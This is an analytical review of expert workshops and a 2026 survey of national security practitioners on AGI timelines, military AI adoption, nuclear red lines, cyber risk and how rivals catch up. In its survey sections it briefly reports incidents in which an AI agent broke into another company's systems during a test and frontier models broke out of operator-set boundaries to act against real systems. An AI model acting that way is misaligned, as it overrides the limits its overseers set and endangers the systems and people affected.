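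These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different rules. Counting chips could help enforce a rule about who trains the largest models and how safely. It would help much less in enforcing a rule against military use, and Brundage himself doubts that signals visible from outside a data center could show whether its work is civilian or military. He has some hope for special hardware that could confirm certain facts about a model without revealing the rest.

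### The proposed AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to keep AI-equipped weapons visibly different from civilian products instead of trying to control AI itself. Other countries could then see a military buildup and still negotiate limits on particular weapons.

They think policy can create such differences. In the 1960s, for example, long-range missiles and the civilian rockets that launched satellites stood on similar sites. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while the civilian rockets stayed above ground, and anyone with a satellite could tell them apart.

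The leading AI countries and companies would form a cartel to do something similar on purpose. Its members might agree on several requirements for military AI:

- a cryptographic watermark identifying a system as military
- specialized chips, or development on networks cut off from civilian ones
- decisions that people can trace and audit, which civilian products wouldn't need
- regular inspections to check that these features are present and working

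Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporters that kept India from buying sensitive nuclear technology until 2008, when it gave India an exemption. Vaynman and Volpe prefer a cartel to rule by one or two superpowers because too many countries and companies can already build capable AI.

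Companies would join for commercial reasons. Some could charge more for certified products, as sellers of certified timber do. Others would fear exclusion, like the American chemical companies that faced losing up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also pay for some of the checking, as they do in the system that tracks where diamonds come from.

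#### What could sink it

A watermark identifies only the systems that carry it, so a country could hide a military program by leaving the mark off and calling the system civilian. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine unmarked civilian systems, which would require the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe say no government will accept. The missile example doesn't solve this problem, because the superpowers dug silos to protect their missiles from attack, and the visible difference was a side effect. A watermark gives a military little comparable benefit.

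Vaynman and Volpe offer a partial answer, arguing that countries in the lead often want rivals to see their strength, since weapons can't deter rivals who don't know about them. Early commitments can also make later cheating riskier, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. These are good reasons for a country confident of its lead to join, but a country that thinks it is losing has less reason to reveal its capabilities.

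In a footnote, they set out the conditions the plan depends on. Members must not be able to hold a secret lead for long or gain much from cheating. Being first to AGI must not give a country a massive advantage in striking its enemies, and the rules must not expose companies' secrets. They think being first is unlikely to give such an advantage, because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time and fairly openly. But a government that believed AGI would be decisive would have the strongest motive to cheat, so the cartel would work best among governments that already think being first matters little.

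### What the October conference agreed and disputed

Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* summarizes two days of panels with experts, scholars and policymakers. Their definition of AGI also requires that a system be able to improve itself, which makes the definition more demanding than Fearon's or Vaynman and Volpe's.

They report that deterrence was "hotly debated", but that participants agreed that nuclear weapons still dominate security among the great powers. Participants expected AI to make armed forces more effective without removing a country's ability to retaliate or suddenly allowing total victory. This is close to Fearon's conclusion, and the report cites his paper for it. Henry had also co-edited the September volume. The consensus shows that Fearon's view had wide support among participants, but it isn't a separate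 finding.

Participants generally agreed that a preemptive strike on data centers developing AGI was unlikely, and worried more about cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war. Panelists also agreed that the country that adopts AI best will probably benefit most from it, and that China was ahead in adoption. They complained that the "AGI race" had no clear timeline, measure or finish line. For international cooperation, they favored narrow promises that others could check, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

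AGI's effect on international politics was less settled. Participants discussed whether AGI would transform it, according to a news item about the event (Perry World House, 2025). Henry and Shattuck write that AGI will probably emerge gradually and reinforce the existing distribution of power, but they don't say how many people thought so.

The November essays give their authors' own views. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, and thinks companies and defense contractors exaggerate it to sell products. Brundage expects AGI, as he defines it, by the end of 2027. A small part of this disagreement comes from their definitions. Lindsay means a single system that exceeds people in *all* cognitive abilities, while Brundage means computers that do nearly all paid computer work better and more cheaply.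 They would still disagree under any shared definition, because Lindsay believes that machines can't supply the judgment and commitment that real decisions depend on. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doesn't predict a date and argues that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than people expect.

Henry and Shattuck write that separate talks on civilian and military AI would be counterproductive, because companies build the models and both sectors use them, and they cite Vaynman and Volpe in support. Their account suggests more agreement than participants showed in a short survey before the conference, when they split evenly on whether to combine international talks on the safety of non-military AI with talks on military AI. The panels may have changed some minds, but nobody repeated the survey afterwards.

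## The 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions for the Institute for Security and Technology, whereas Perry World House's survey of its conference participants was short and covered few subjects. The institute's numbers need to be read with some care, because many come from only part of the group and the institute misstates a few in its own publicity.

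### Who answered

The respondents were a convenience sample, a little under a third of the 350 people invited. About 97 of the 111 (87 percent) had worked or still worked for the U.S. government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President.

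National security practitioners rarely fill in surveys. Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch that her institute had found them very difficult to reach in the past (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

Eighty-five percent of respondents worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job, and 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Asked for their main areas of expertise, 55 percent chose technology or technology policy and 35 percent chose defense, which included weapons and command and control. The typical respondent probably knows more about how Washington makes AI policy than about how a brigade or a submarine would use AI.

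Everyone answered questions about their background, AI's general risks and timelines, warfare, and policy. Respondents could also choose optional sections that matched their expertise. 42 people answered the section on cybersecurity, 42 the section on nuclear weapons, and 25 the section on chemical and biological weapons. Percentages are based on the number of people who gave a valid answer to each question, so 57 percent means 24 people in the cybersecurity section but would mean 63 in the full sample.

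Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound sensible. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored the ones near the top.

Respondents answered the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that it opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed just before news that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems during a test by OpenAI. She said in the survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that she was sure such incidents would have influenced the results.

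### When they expected AGI and ASI

For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event happening. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 for AGI sees a one-in-ten chance of it by 2028, even odds by 2032, and a one-in-ten chance that it comes after 2050. The researchers treat the middle year as the person's best guess, and the outer years show how unsure the person is.

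The median best guess for AGI was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents chose 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent chose 2035 or earlier. The 80 percent is the share of respondents who saw at least even odds of AGI by 2035, not the probability they gave it. The median year for 90 percent confidence was 2040.

Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent year later than their 50 percent year. Two had exactly reversed the order, so the researchers swapped their outer years. For the other 17, the researchers kept the middle year and discarded the outer two. Other respondents may also have misread the question but happened to give years in a valid order, so the median best guess is more trustworthy than the 2040 figure.

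The researchers also combined the forecasts into a single curve. They gave each respondent a bell curve centered on the best guess, whose early and late halves could differ in width. They repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve, rejecting any year before 2026. The combined curve is smooth partly because they chose a bell shape, and they present it only as a supplement to the raw answers.

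#### Why the gap is five years and not six

The median forecast for the move from AGI to ASI was 2038, six years after the median for AGI. Yet the median gap between the two was five years. Both figures can be right, because the gap is a median of each person's own gap. Three invented respondents show how this works:

| Respondent | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
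| B | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| C | 2036 | 2040 | 4 years |
| Median | 2032 | 2038 | 5 years |

B has the middle answer for AGI and for the gap, but A has the middle answer for ASI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81 percent expected ASI within ten years of AGI. This figure probably leaves out the 20 respondents who said the move to ASI would never occur. If it covered all 111 respondents, 90 of them would have expected ASI within a decade, which is all but one of the 91 who didn't answer "never". If it leaves out the 20, it represents about 74 people, or two-thirds of the full sample.

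In the Ottawa scenarios, ASI was expected to follow AGI almost at once. A five-year gap would give armed forces a few years to work with human-level AI, but a military that took five years to adopt it would finish at about the time ASI arrived.

#### How the dates compare with other forecasts

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. One of the two forecasts they cite is for "weakly general" AI, which is easier to reach than human-level ability in all domains.

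The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped design the survey, also ran a panel that gave a much later date. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median AI expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median year for it was 2050. Their overall even-odds date would be later than 2050, because that figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that it wouldn't happen this century. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, overlapping with the first days of the survey.

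Some of the difference comes from the definition of AGI. The panel's AGI had to be on sale and outperform a professional in the top 10 percent of *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system could have human-level knowledge in all domains and still be too expensive to qualify. Nobody asked either group to use the other's definition, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 18-year difference would remain if they had used the same one.

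The experts' later date isn't necessarily more reliable. The same panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. A preview of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the panel had finished answering. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its speed, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it more. Short-term errors like these don't prove that the practitioners' date of 2032 is right, but they make the experts' later date a weaker reason to reject it.

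### Loss of control and catastrophe

Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent and clustered toward the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release misreported this as the share of respondents who expected it to happen, writing that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", and the institute's web summary of the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues repeats the mistake. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili overstated the result by saying respondents were "very confident"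 that it would happen, although half of them put the chance at 33 percent or less.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause one, and 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

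The practitioners also gave the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept for the wealth and power that leadership in AI could bring. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

#### The 61 percent

The institute's most prominent finding compares these two answers. It reports that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, so the numbers are small:

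- About 25 people (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit.
- About 9 people (16 percent) put the two in the same range.
- About 22 people (39 percent) put the risk in a lower range than their limit.

The 61 percent is therefore about 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. But in the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, attribute the view to "a majority of respondents", and the press release describes it as the view of a majority of national security experts.

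The nine people in the middle group may not have estimated a risk above their own limit. Respondents chose from ranges, so someone who picked "1 to 5 percent" both times might think the risk is 1 percent and the limit is 4 percent. Without those nine, fewer than half of the 56 gave an estimate clearly above their limit.

These answers also don't show that the respondents want the United States to stop pursuing AI leadership. One question covers the risk of a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI, including China's or a terrorist group's, while the other covers the risk respondents would accept in pursuing leadership. A respondent could put the total risk at 10 percent and the acceptable risk at 5 percent, yet believe that 8 of the 10 points would remain if the United States dropped out. That person would be over the limit in the institute's comparison, even though they believe pursuing leadership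 adds only 2 points of risk, well below the 5 they would accept.

### What AI would do for the armed forces

Respondents ranked their top three concerns about the military's use of AI, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The highest-scoring concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions until human commanders could no longer control them. Sixty-two percent put it in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorization came second, and rivals' AI eroding America's technological superiority came third.

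The first concern is partly about competition too. If an enemy's system picks its targets in seconds, a commander who takes ten minutes to check a recommendation may lose the ships it was meant to save. Each side's speed then gives the other a reason to remove people from the process, much as in the "flash war" that Brundage describes.

Seventy-three percent of respondents named cyber defense and network resilience among the most significant military opportunities, and 61 percent named intelligence analysis and threat prediction. Logistics and the development of new capabilities ranked lower. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity.

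These favorites depend heavily on software, but respondents wanted to spend on other technologies too. Given 100 points to divide among six combinations of AI with another technology, they gave software and cybersecurity an average of 22. Robotics, biotechnology, quantum technology, sensors and autonomous weapons each averaged within two points of 17, roughly what an even split would have given them.

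#### What holds adoption back

The researchers asked open questions about what would help or hinder the U.S. military in integrating AI, and sorted the written answers into themes. The most common theme was people. Respondents wanted a workforce that understands what AI can and can't do, and said the government has too few staff with technical skills.

Many respondents thought data was a tighter constraint than talent or compute. The armed forces keep their data in separate systems, under different classification rules, and the systems often can't exchange it. An AI that plans resupply, for instance, needs data on where the ships are, how much fuel they have and which are under repair. If those records are in three databases that can't connect, a more capable model won't produce a much better plan.

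Roughly a quarter of the answers about constraints cited slow, outdated procurement. Others cited a culture in which nobody can risk running a program that fails. Several respondents thought leaders could change this by reorganizing their forces and accepting some failed experiments. One respondent argued that adoption matters more than invention, writing that "whichever military has the highest learning rate will outperform others", even with slightly worse AI.

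Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the binding constraints are human and institutional, "not the technology itself", but their evidence is more mixed. Data architecture is at least partly a technical problem, and many respondents complained about the models when answering a different question. They thought it might be impossible to stop AI from making things up, and one said that companies' models "fail drastically" in national security work.

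It's also unclear whether respondents had in mind today's models or the AGI that most of them expected by 2032, because the researchers asked about integrating AI in general. An AI as good as a human expert might clean up military databases or write the software to connect them, but it couldn't give itself permission to read classified files or persuade Congress to change how the Pentagon buys things.

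Respondents also said the government has no independent way of testing AI systems, so it has to trust companies' claims. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, called this a key finding. RAND's players had the same difficulty in Two Moonshots, when a company told them it had built AGI.

### Which decisions should stay with people

Respondents chose from a list the red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. They agreed most on nuclear weapons.

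| Proposed red line | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| People, not AI, make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96 percent |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89 percent |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70 percent |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67 percent |
| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65 percent |
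| No killing without human authorization | 56 percent |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52 percent |

Support for banning autonomous killing looks low, given that it ranked second among the military concerns. Some respondents may have been thinking of defensive weapons, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, where a ship could be hit while waiting for permission to fire. Others may have left this red line unmarked because they considered it less urgent than the rest of the list, not because they opposed it.

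The two-thirds who would ban autonomous cyber operations may also have to make exceptions for defense. Respondents in the cyber section thought AI's greatest promise was in automatically finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers could use them, and a ban that covered defense would rule out much of that.

Congress has moved toward the most popular red line. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting as well.

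Requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't limit how much that person relies on AI. In the nuclear section, 62 percent of the 42 respondents put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks. The same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, under time pressure. A president who has ten minutes to decide and only an AI's account of the incoming attack would meet that requirement and might still start a war over a false alarm.

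Half of the respondents to the nuclear section were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command, and 21 percent viewed it positively. One worry was that a weaker country might build an AI-enabled "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate even if the country's leaders are dead, and that the system would malfunction. This fits Horowitz's argument that countries unsure of their ability to retaliate have more reason to hand decisions to machines.

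Seventy-six percent of the same 42 people expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. This is consistent with Fearon's argument that AGI wouldn't let one country escape another's nuclear weapons, because a higher risk of false alarms would also affect stability. In the written answers, respondents feared accidental nuclear war most.

Respondents in the full sample broadly favored international limits. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Their greatest diplomatic concern was the lack of international norms for military AI, which more than a third rated "extremely concerning". No one gave that rating to any other risk on the list. Opinions rarely divide so neatly, so the form or the data may have been faulty.

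### Cyber attack and defense

Only 16 percent of the full sample, or 18 people at most, named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise. Even if all of them answered the cyber section, they were fewer than half of its 42 respondents, whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe as "mostly cybersecurity experts".

Fifty-seven percent of the 42 expected AI to shift the balance between attack and defense toward attackers in the near term. Yet 81 percent said AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list within five years, and 88 percent expected significant or transformational gains for defense. These results are compatible because defenders can improve a great deal while attackers improve more. For example, a power company that uses AI to fix flaws twice as fast would still be less safe if intruders used AI to exploit them five times as fast.

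Finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it ranked at the top of respondents' hopes and fears. Half named finding and patching vulnerabilities among the defensive capabilities most likely to improve. Fifty-two percent called AI's ability to find and weaponize vulnerabilities a critical risk, more than for any other cyber capability. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender who finds a flaw still has to test a fix and install it on every machine, often without interrupting service.

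Respondents didn't expect this advantage to go mainly to whoever has the best AI. Sixty-eight percent put the lower barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers among their top three challenges, just behind the speed of attacks, at 70 percent. In written answers, they worried most about water systems, rural power companies and other essential services with little money for security. They expected AI to exploit ordinary weaknesses very efficiently and worried less about wholly new kinds of attack.

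In a contest between great powers, the country with the best cyber AI could do more damage, but it might also have thousands of poorly defended utilities that a weaker model could break into. The survey's question about attackers and defenders doesn't separate states from criminals, so the 57 percent can't show which country would have the advantage.

None of the 42 were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Forty-eight percent said whether they could would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. In July and August 2026, after the survey had closed, several incidents came to light in which, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a frontier model broke out of the boundaries its operators had set and acted against real systems.

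The press release also overstates the demand for regulation by saying that 93 percent favored mandatory rules on AI's cyber risks. That figure includes every respondent in the section who wanted some kind of standard, whether industry-specific, federal or a mixture. Only 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

Of the 25 respondents to the chemical and biological section, 52 percent also thought AI favored attack. About a third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons, and a slightly larger group expected it to within two or three years. At the launch, a panelist mistakenly said that 70 percent thought AI was already increasing the risk, but that figure combined the two groups. Respondents accepted that AI can help design pathogens, but many said that growing, storing and spreading them was still harder.

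### War, China and the missing question

Respondents were divided on how AI would change conflict. The largest group, 32 percent, was unsure. Another 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15 percent expected no significant change.

Respondents were more definite about the United States and China. Fifty-four percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between them, 7 percent thought it would reduce it, and 27 percent were uncertain. The other 12 percent wrote their own answers, most of them saying the effect depended on factors such as how the two countries used AI, which held the advantage and how the balance changed over time.

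Those few written answers are about as close as the published results come to the dispute over being first. No reported question asks whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, how long its lead would last or whether better software would be enough. The 13 additional charts in Appendix A don't address these issues either. They cover cyber operations, nuclear command, biological and chemical weapons, catastrophe risk and AI's effect on command and control. The report doesn't reprint the questionnaire, so the researchers may have asked more than they reported, but it would have been odd to omit a result on decisive advantage.

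The project's original aims also omitted the balance of power between countries. In *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology said it wanted to learn about capability thresholds, benefits and harms, timelines, ways of governing AI and policymakers' appetite for risk.

One respondent suggested that the contest between American and Chinese laboratories might matter less than which country's models become the default for governments, armed forces and businesses in the rest of the world. On this view, a country could become the default supplier with AI that was slightly worse but cheaper and easier to adopt.

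## Where the groups agree: slow adoption, fast spread and scarce inputs

The meetings and the survey often dealt with the same questions, but no readout covers all of them. The table compares eight convenings on six propositions. "Affirmed" means the readout reports the view and no opposition to it. "Disputed" means people disagreed about the proposition or rejected it, or the organizers assumed different answers in different places. A dash means the readout contains no position on the proposition, or only a passing remark.

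| Proposition | OpenAI–Berkeley workshop | Livermore workshop | Two Moonshots | Ottawa workshop | Capitol roundtable | Penn–RAND papers | Perry World House conference | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militaries adopt AI slowly | — | Affirmed | — | Disputed | — | Disputed | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Capabilities spread quickly to rivals | — | Affirmed | — | Disputed | — | Affirmed | — | Affirmed |
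| Compute limits AI progress | — | Affirmed | Disputed | Disputed | — | — | Affirmed | — |
| Governments can't check AI claims themselves | Affirmed | — | Affirmed | — | Affirmed | Disputed | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| A software lead is decisive | — | — | Disputed | Disputed | — | Disputed | Disputed | — |
| Warning will come before AGI | — | — | — | Disputed | Disputed | — | — | Disputed |

The table leaves out the CNAS workshop, which addressed none of the six questions. It also leaves out *Intelligence Rising* and RAND's other scenarios, because their rules or scripts fixed the answers to several of the questions in advance.

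The groups agree less than a reader of any two or three readouts might expect, since 22 of the table's 48 cells are dashes. The most widely shared view is that governments can't check claims about AI for themselves, which five of the eight groups affirmed. Three groups affirmed slow adoption, three affirmed fast spread, and two affirmed that compute limits progress. None affirmed that a software lead is decisive or that there will be warning.

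The support for fast spread also differs in weight. In the survey, it comes from a few respondents, who wrote that the national security community was slow to grasp how quickly capabilities reach competitors. In the Penn–RAND papers, it comes from Vaynman and Volpe, who expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time.

### From an available model to one that forces use

A soldier can start using a commercial chatbot on a phone within minutes, but the military has to complete several steps before a unit can rely on a model in its work.

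1. Data access. Developers need the armed forces' own scattered records. In the foreword to the survey report, Shanahan and Reiner write that the Pentagon learned from its early AI projects that algorithms fail where the data is dirtiest.
2. Security approval. Officials have to decide whether a model is safe to run on military networks, and part of the danger may come from its training data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab into a public web archive that many developers use for training. In November 2024 the archive held 37 English-language items from a pro-Kremlin network, and a year later it held about 40,000. The lab also got one of Meta's open models to reproduce a Russian state media article almost word for word. Blocking the website afterwards doesn't help, because only retraining removes what a model has already learned.
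3. Procurement. The military needs a budget, a contract and a supplier that accepts its terms. Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous targeting and domestic mass surveillance.
4. Testing. Testers have to find out how often the tool fails in the conditions where people will use it. Participants at the Perry World House conference wanted strict performance thresholds for uses such as target selection, with continued monitoring in case the model's accuracy slips. They thought logistics and maintenance tools could act more freely, as long as they left an audit trail.
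5. Training. Users have to learn when to distrust the tool. Henry and Shattuck warn that an operator who gets more recommendations than anyone could check becomes a rubber stamp, and suggest displays that make the system's uncertainty obvious.
6. Doctrine. Commanders have to settle who decides what, reorganize units around the answer, and practice fighting when the AI fails or an enemy cuts the connection to it.

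If each step took six months and had to wait for the previous one to end, the whole process would take three years. Some steps can overlap, but testers need realistic data and instructors need a working tool.

Much of this delay applies only to the first system. Once a military has connected its records and trained its people, it should be able to switch to a better model much faster, although it would still have to test each new model for new ways of failing. A military that already uses a mediocre model may therefore field an excellent one sooner than a rival that has waited.

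#### Where the Pentagon has sped up and where it has stalled

American policy in 2026 has put speed first. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to bring frontier models to troops and intelligence analysts faster and to rewrite its directive on autonomy in weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress created a standard framework for assessing models and a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI.

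Leaders can use measures like these to speed up approvals and contracts directly. They have less control over the state of the records or the way units fight, because thousands of people have to change those. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in nearly every wave of technology, from cloud computing to drone swarms, the Pentagon has faced the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and a capability that forces use. They leave open whether the new committees and strategies will break the pattern.

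The dispute with Anthropic shows how a contract can stall even when the technology and the political will exist. Within a few months, it had also prompted members of Congress to introduce three bills that would write restrictions like Anthropic's into federal law. If one passed, the Pentagon couldn't avoid the restrictions by switching suppliers.

Slow adoption isn't inevitable, however. Henry and Shattuck cite the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where militaries took up AI tools both from the bottom up and from the top down. A unit that is losing people every week has good reason to try an imperfect tool. In the Ottawa workshop's AI Stall scenario, the leading powers rapidly integrate AI into their armed forces even though the technology has barely improved. Brundage expects competition to make militaries less cautious in peacetime too.

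Even the experts who said militaries are slow to adopt AI were unsure how slow. Before the Perry World House conference, participants split 56 to 44 percent on whether major militaries would use AI tools for most of their operational planning by 2030. Those percentages would fit a 9 to 7 vote, which two people could have reversed by changing their minds.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the table, namely that peacetime militaries are slow to adopt AI for the first time. Nobody has shown that the delay must last five years rather than two, or that it would continue during a war.

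### How quickly rivals catch up

Chinese models have come much closer to American ones on standard tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress also found that China's frontier models were narrowing the gap.

A gap in points is hard to interpret, partly because most tests have a maximum score. Suppose the American model improves from 80 to 97 out of 100 while the Chinese model improves from 63 to 94. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 3, but the American model could have gained at most 20 points. On a harder test, the same two models might score 60 and 35. The small gap on the first test shows that Chinese models can now do most of what it measures, but they might still be much worse at planning a military campaign.

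A gap measured in time is more useful for judging how long a lead lasts. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cites a report that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 about seven months later, in December. By then OpenAI had released o1, a newer kind of model, so DeepSeek had caught up only to where OpenAI had been in the spring. This is a single comparison, and it is now almost two years old.

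Both measures cover only models that companies have released. A company that kept its best model to itself would have a larger lead than the public tests suggest.

#### The routes

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list several ways for followers to close the gap, along with steps that would hold them back.

| Route | What the follower does | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Downloads the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, then runs or modifies it | Developers keep their best models closed |
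| Theft | Breaks into a developer's computers and copies the same file | AI companies improve their security |
| Training on a rival's outputs, or "distillation" | Puts a great many questions to a better model and trains its own model on the answers | Developers limit access to their best models |
| Independent discovery | Builds a similar model with its own chips, energy, data and researchers | Governments restrict access to those inputs |

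A follower that downloads or steals the weights gets an exact copy immediately and needs only enough chips to run it. Theft is more dangerous for the leader than downloading, because it can end a long lead overnight without the leader noticing. Distillation takes more work and produces a less complete copy, since the new model learns mainly from the answers its makers collected from the original. Independent discovery is usually the slowest route, but a country that succeeds also has the people and knowledge to build the next model.

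The countermeasures have drawbacks for the leader. A developer that withholds its best model from customers makes distillation harder, but it loses sales that could fund the next model, and its own country's businesses and armed forces have to use a weaker model.

States can also trade for AI. In July 2026 The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde reported that Russia had given China combat data from Ukraine in return for AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited from the exchange. If the report is right, each country got what it lacked, since China has little recent experience of war and Russia's AI is weaker than China's.

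#### When the past may be a poor guide

None of these routes guarantees that followers will keep up. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that the first developer to automate AI research could widen its lead.

The recent record is good evidence that released capabilities spread within months or a few years, but much weaker evidence that the same would happen with a model that a company or government keeps secret, guards well and uses to build its successor. Participants at the Capitol roundtable also worried about spread, especially to groups that might build advanced weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists doesn't report how quickly they expected it.

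### Chips and power, or data and institutions

People at these meetings said that scarce chips and electricity limit how fast anyone can build better AI. They also said that shortcomings in data and institutions limit how fast a military can use the AI it already has. These claims are easy to confuse, and both may be true, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

Many survey respondents considered data a tighter constraint than compute, but they were asked about integrating AI into the armed forces. The Livermore panelists, who expected chips, energy and money to slow AI down, were discussing the cost of training larger models. Because the two groups addressed different questions, their answers don't show a disagreement, and the survey has a dash in the compute row.

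#### Building frontier AI

Participants at the Perry World House conference said the United States had a real but fragile advantage in compute. The supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few sources of critical minerals, lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) and advanced packaging (which joins several chips into one unit). Data centers also need suitable sites, water and enormous amounts of power. The participants argued that if public services and the military come to depend on AI, a reliable electricity supply could matter at least as much as the quality of the models.

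They also wanted governments to track things they can measure, such as how much computation a country performs each month, how much electrical power it has secured and whether it has reliable access to minerals. Henry and Shattuck don't give figures for any of these.

The Special Competitive Studies Project compares the two countries' resources, but its figures date from 2023 or earlier and give little information about the data centers companies have built since.

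- China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, twice the American total of 4,439.
- The United States had about half of the world's hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, in a 2021 count.
- American companies accounted for nearly half of global chip sales in 2023.
- China's government had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least double what the U.S. federal government had committed.

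China's advantage in electricity is less decisive than the figures make it look. A data center that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (one gigawatt times 8,760 hours), or 0.2 percent of what the United States generated in 2022. Fifty of them would use about 10 percent. A few giant data centers would not use up either country's electricity. The harder problem is getting a gigawatt to one place quickly, which depends on power lines, permits and equipment. The think tank proposed building a government AGI cluster on a military base in the Washington area, partly because permits would come faster there.

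The chip figure counts sales by company nationality, not by where the chips are made, so an American company could dominate the market and still lose its supply in a war over Taiwan.

Not everyone thought hardware was the main constraint. The Special Competitive Studies Project argued that AGI is "not a pure hardware game" and that the United States could therefore pursue several crash programs at once. Predd and colleagues report that the Two Moonshots players looked to capital and government data as well as energy. In the Ottawa workshop's AI Stall scenario, more efficient algorithms, chips and data centers largely offset the added energy demand from heavier use.

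Efficiency gains tend to help followers. If researchers get the same performance from a tenth of the computation, the leader can use the freed chips to build something better, but a country with a tenth of the leader's chips can now build what the leader had before. A shortage of compute may therefore do more to slow progress at the frontier than to stop others from matching last year's models.

#### Using it in the armed forces

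The survey respondents are probably right that data matters more than compute for today's military uses. With AGI, compute could become just as important, because even a military with excellent data and well-trained staff would be limited by how many copies of a model it could run.

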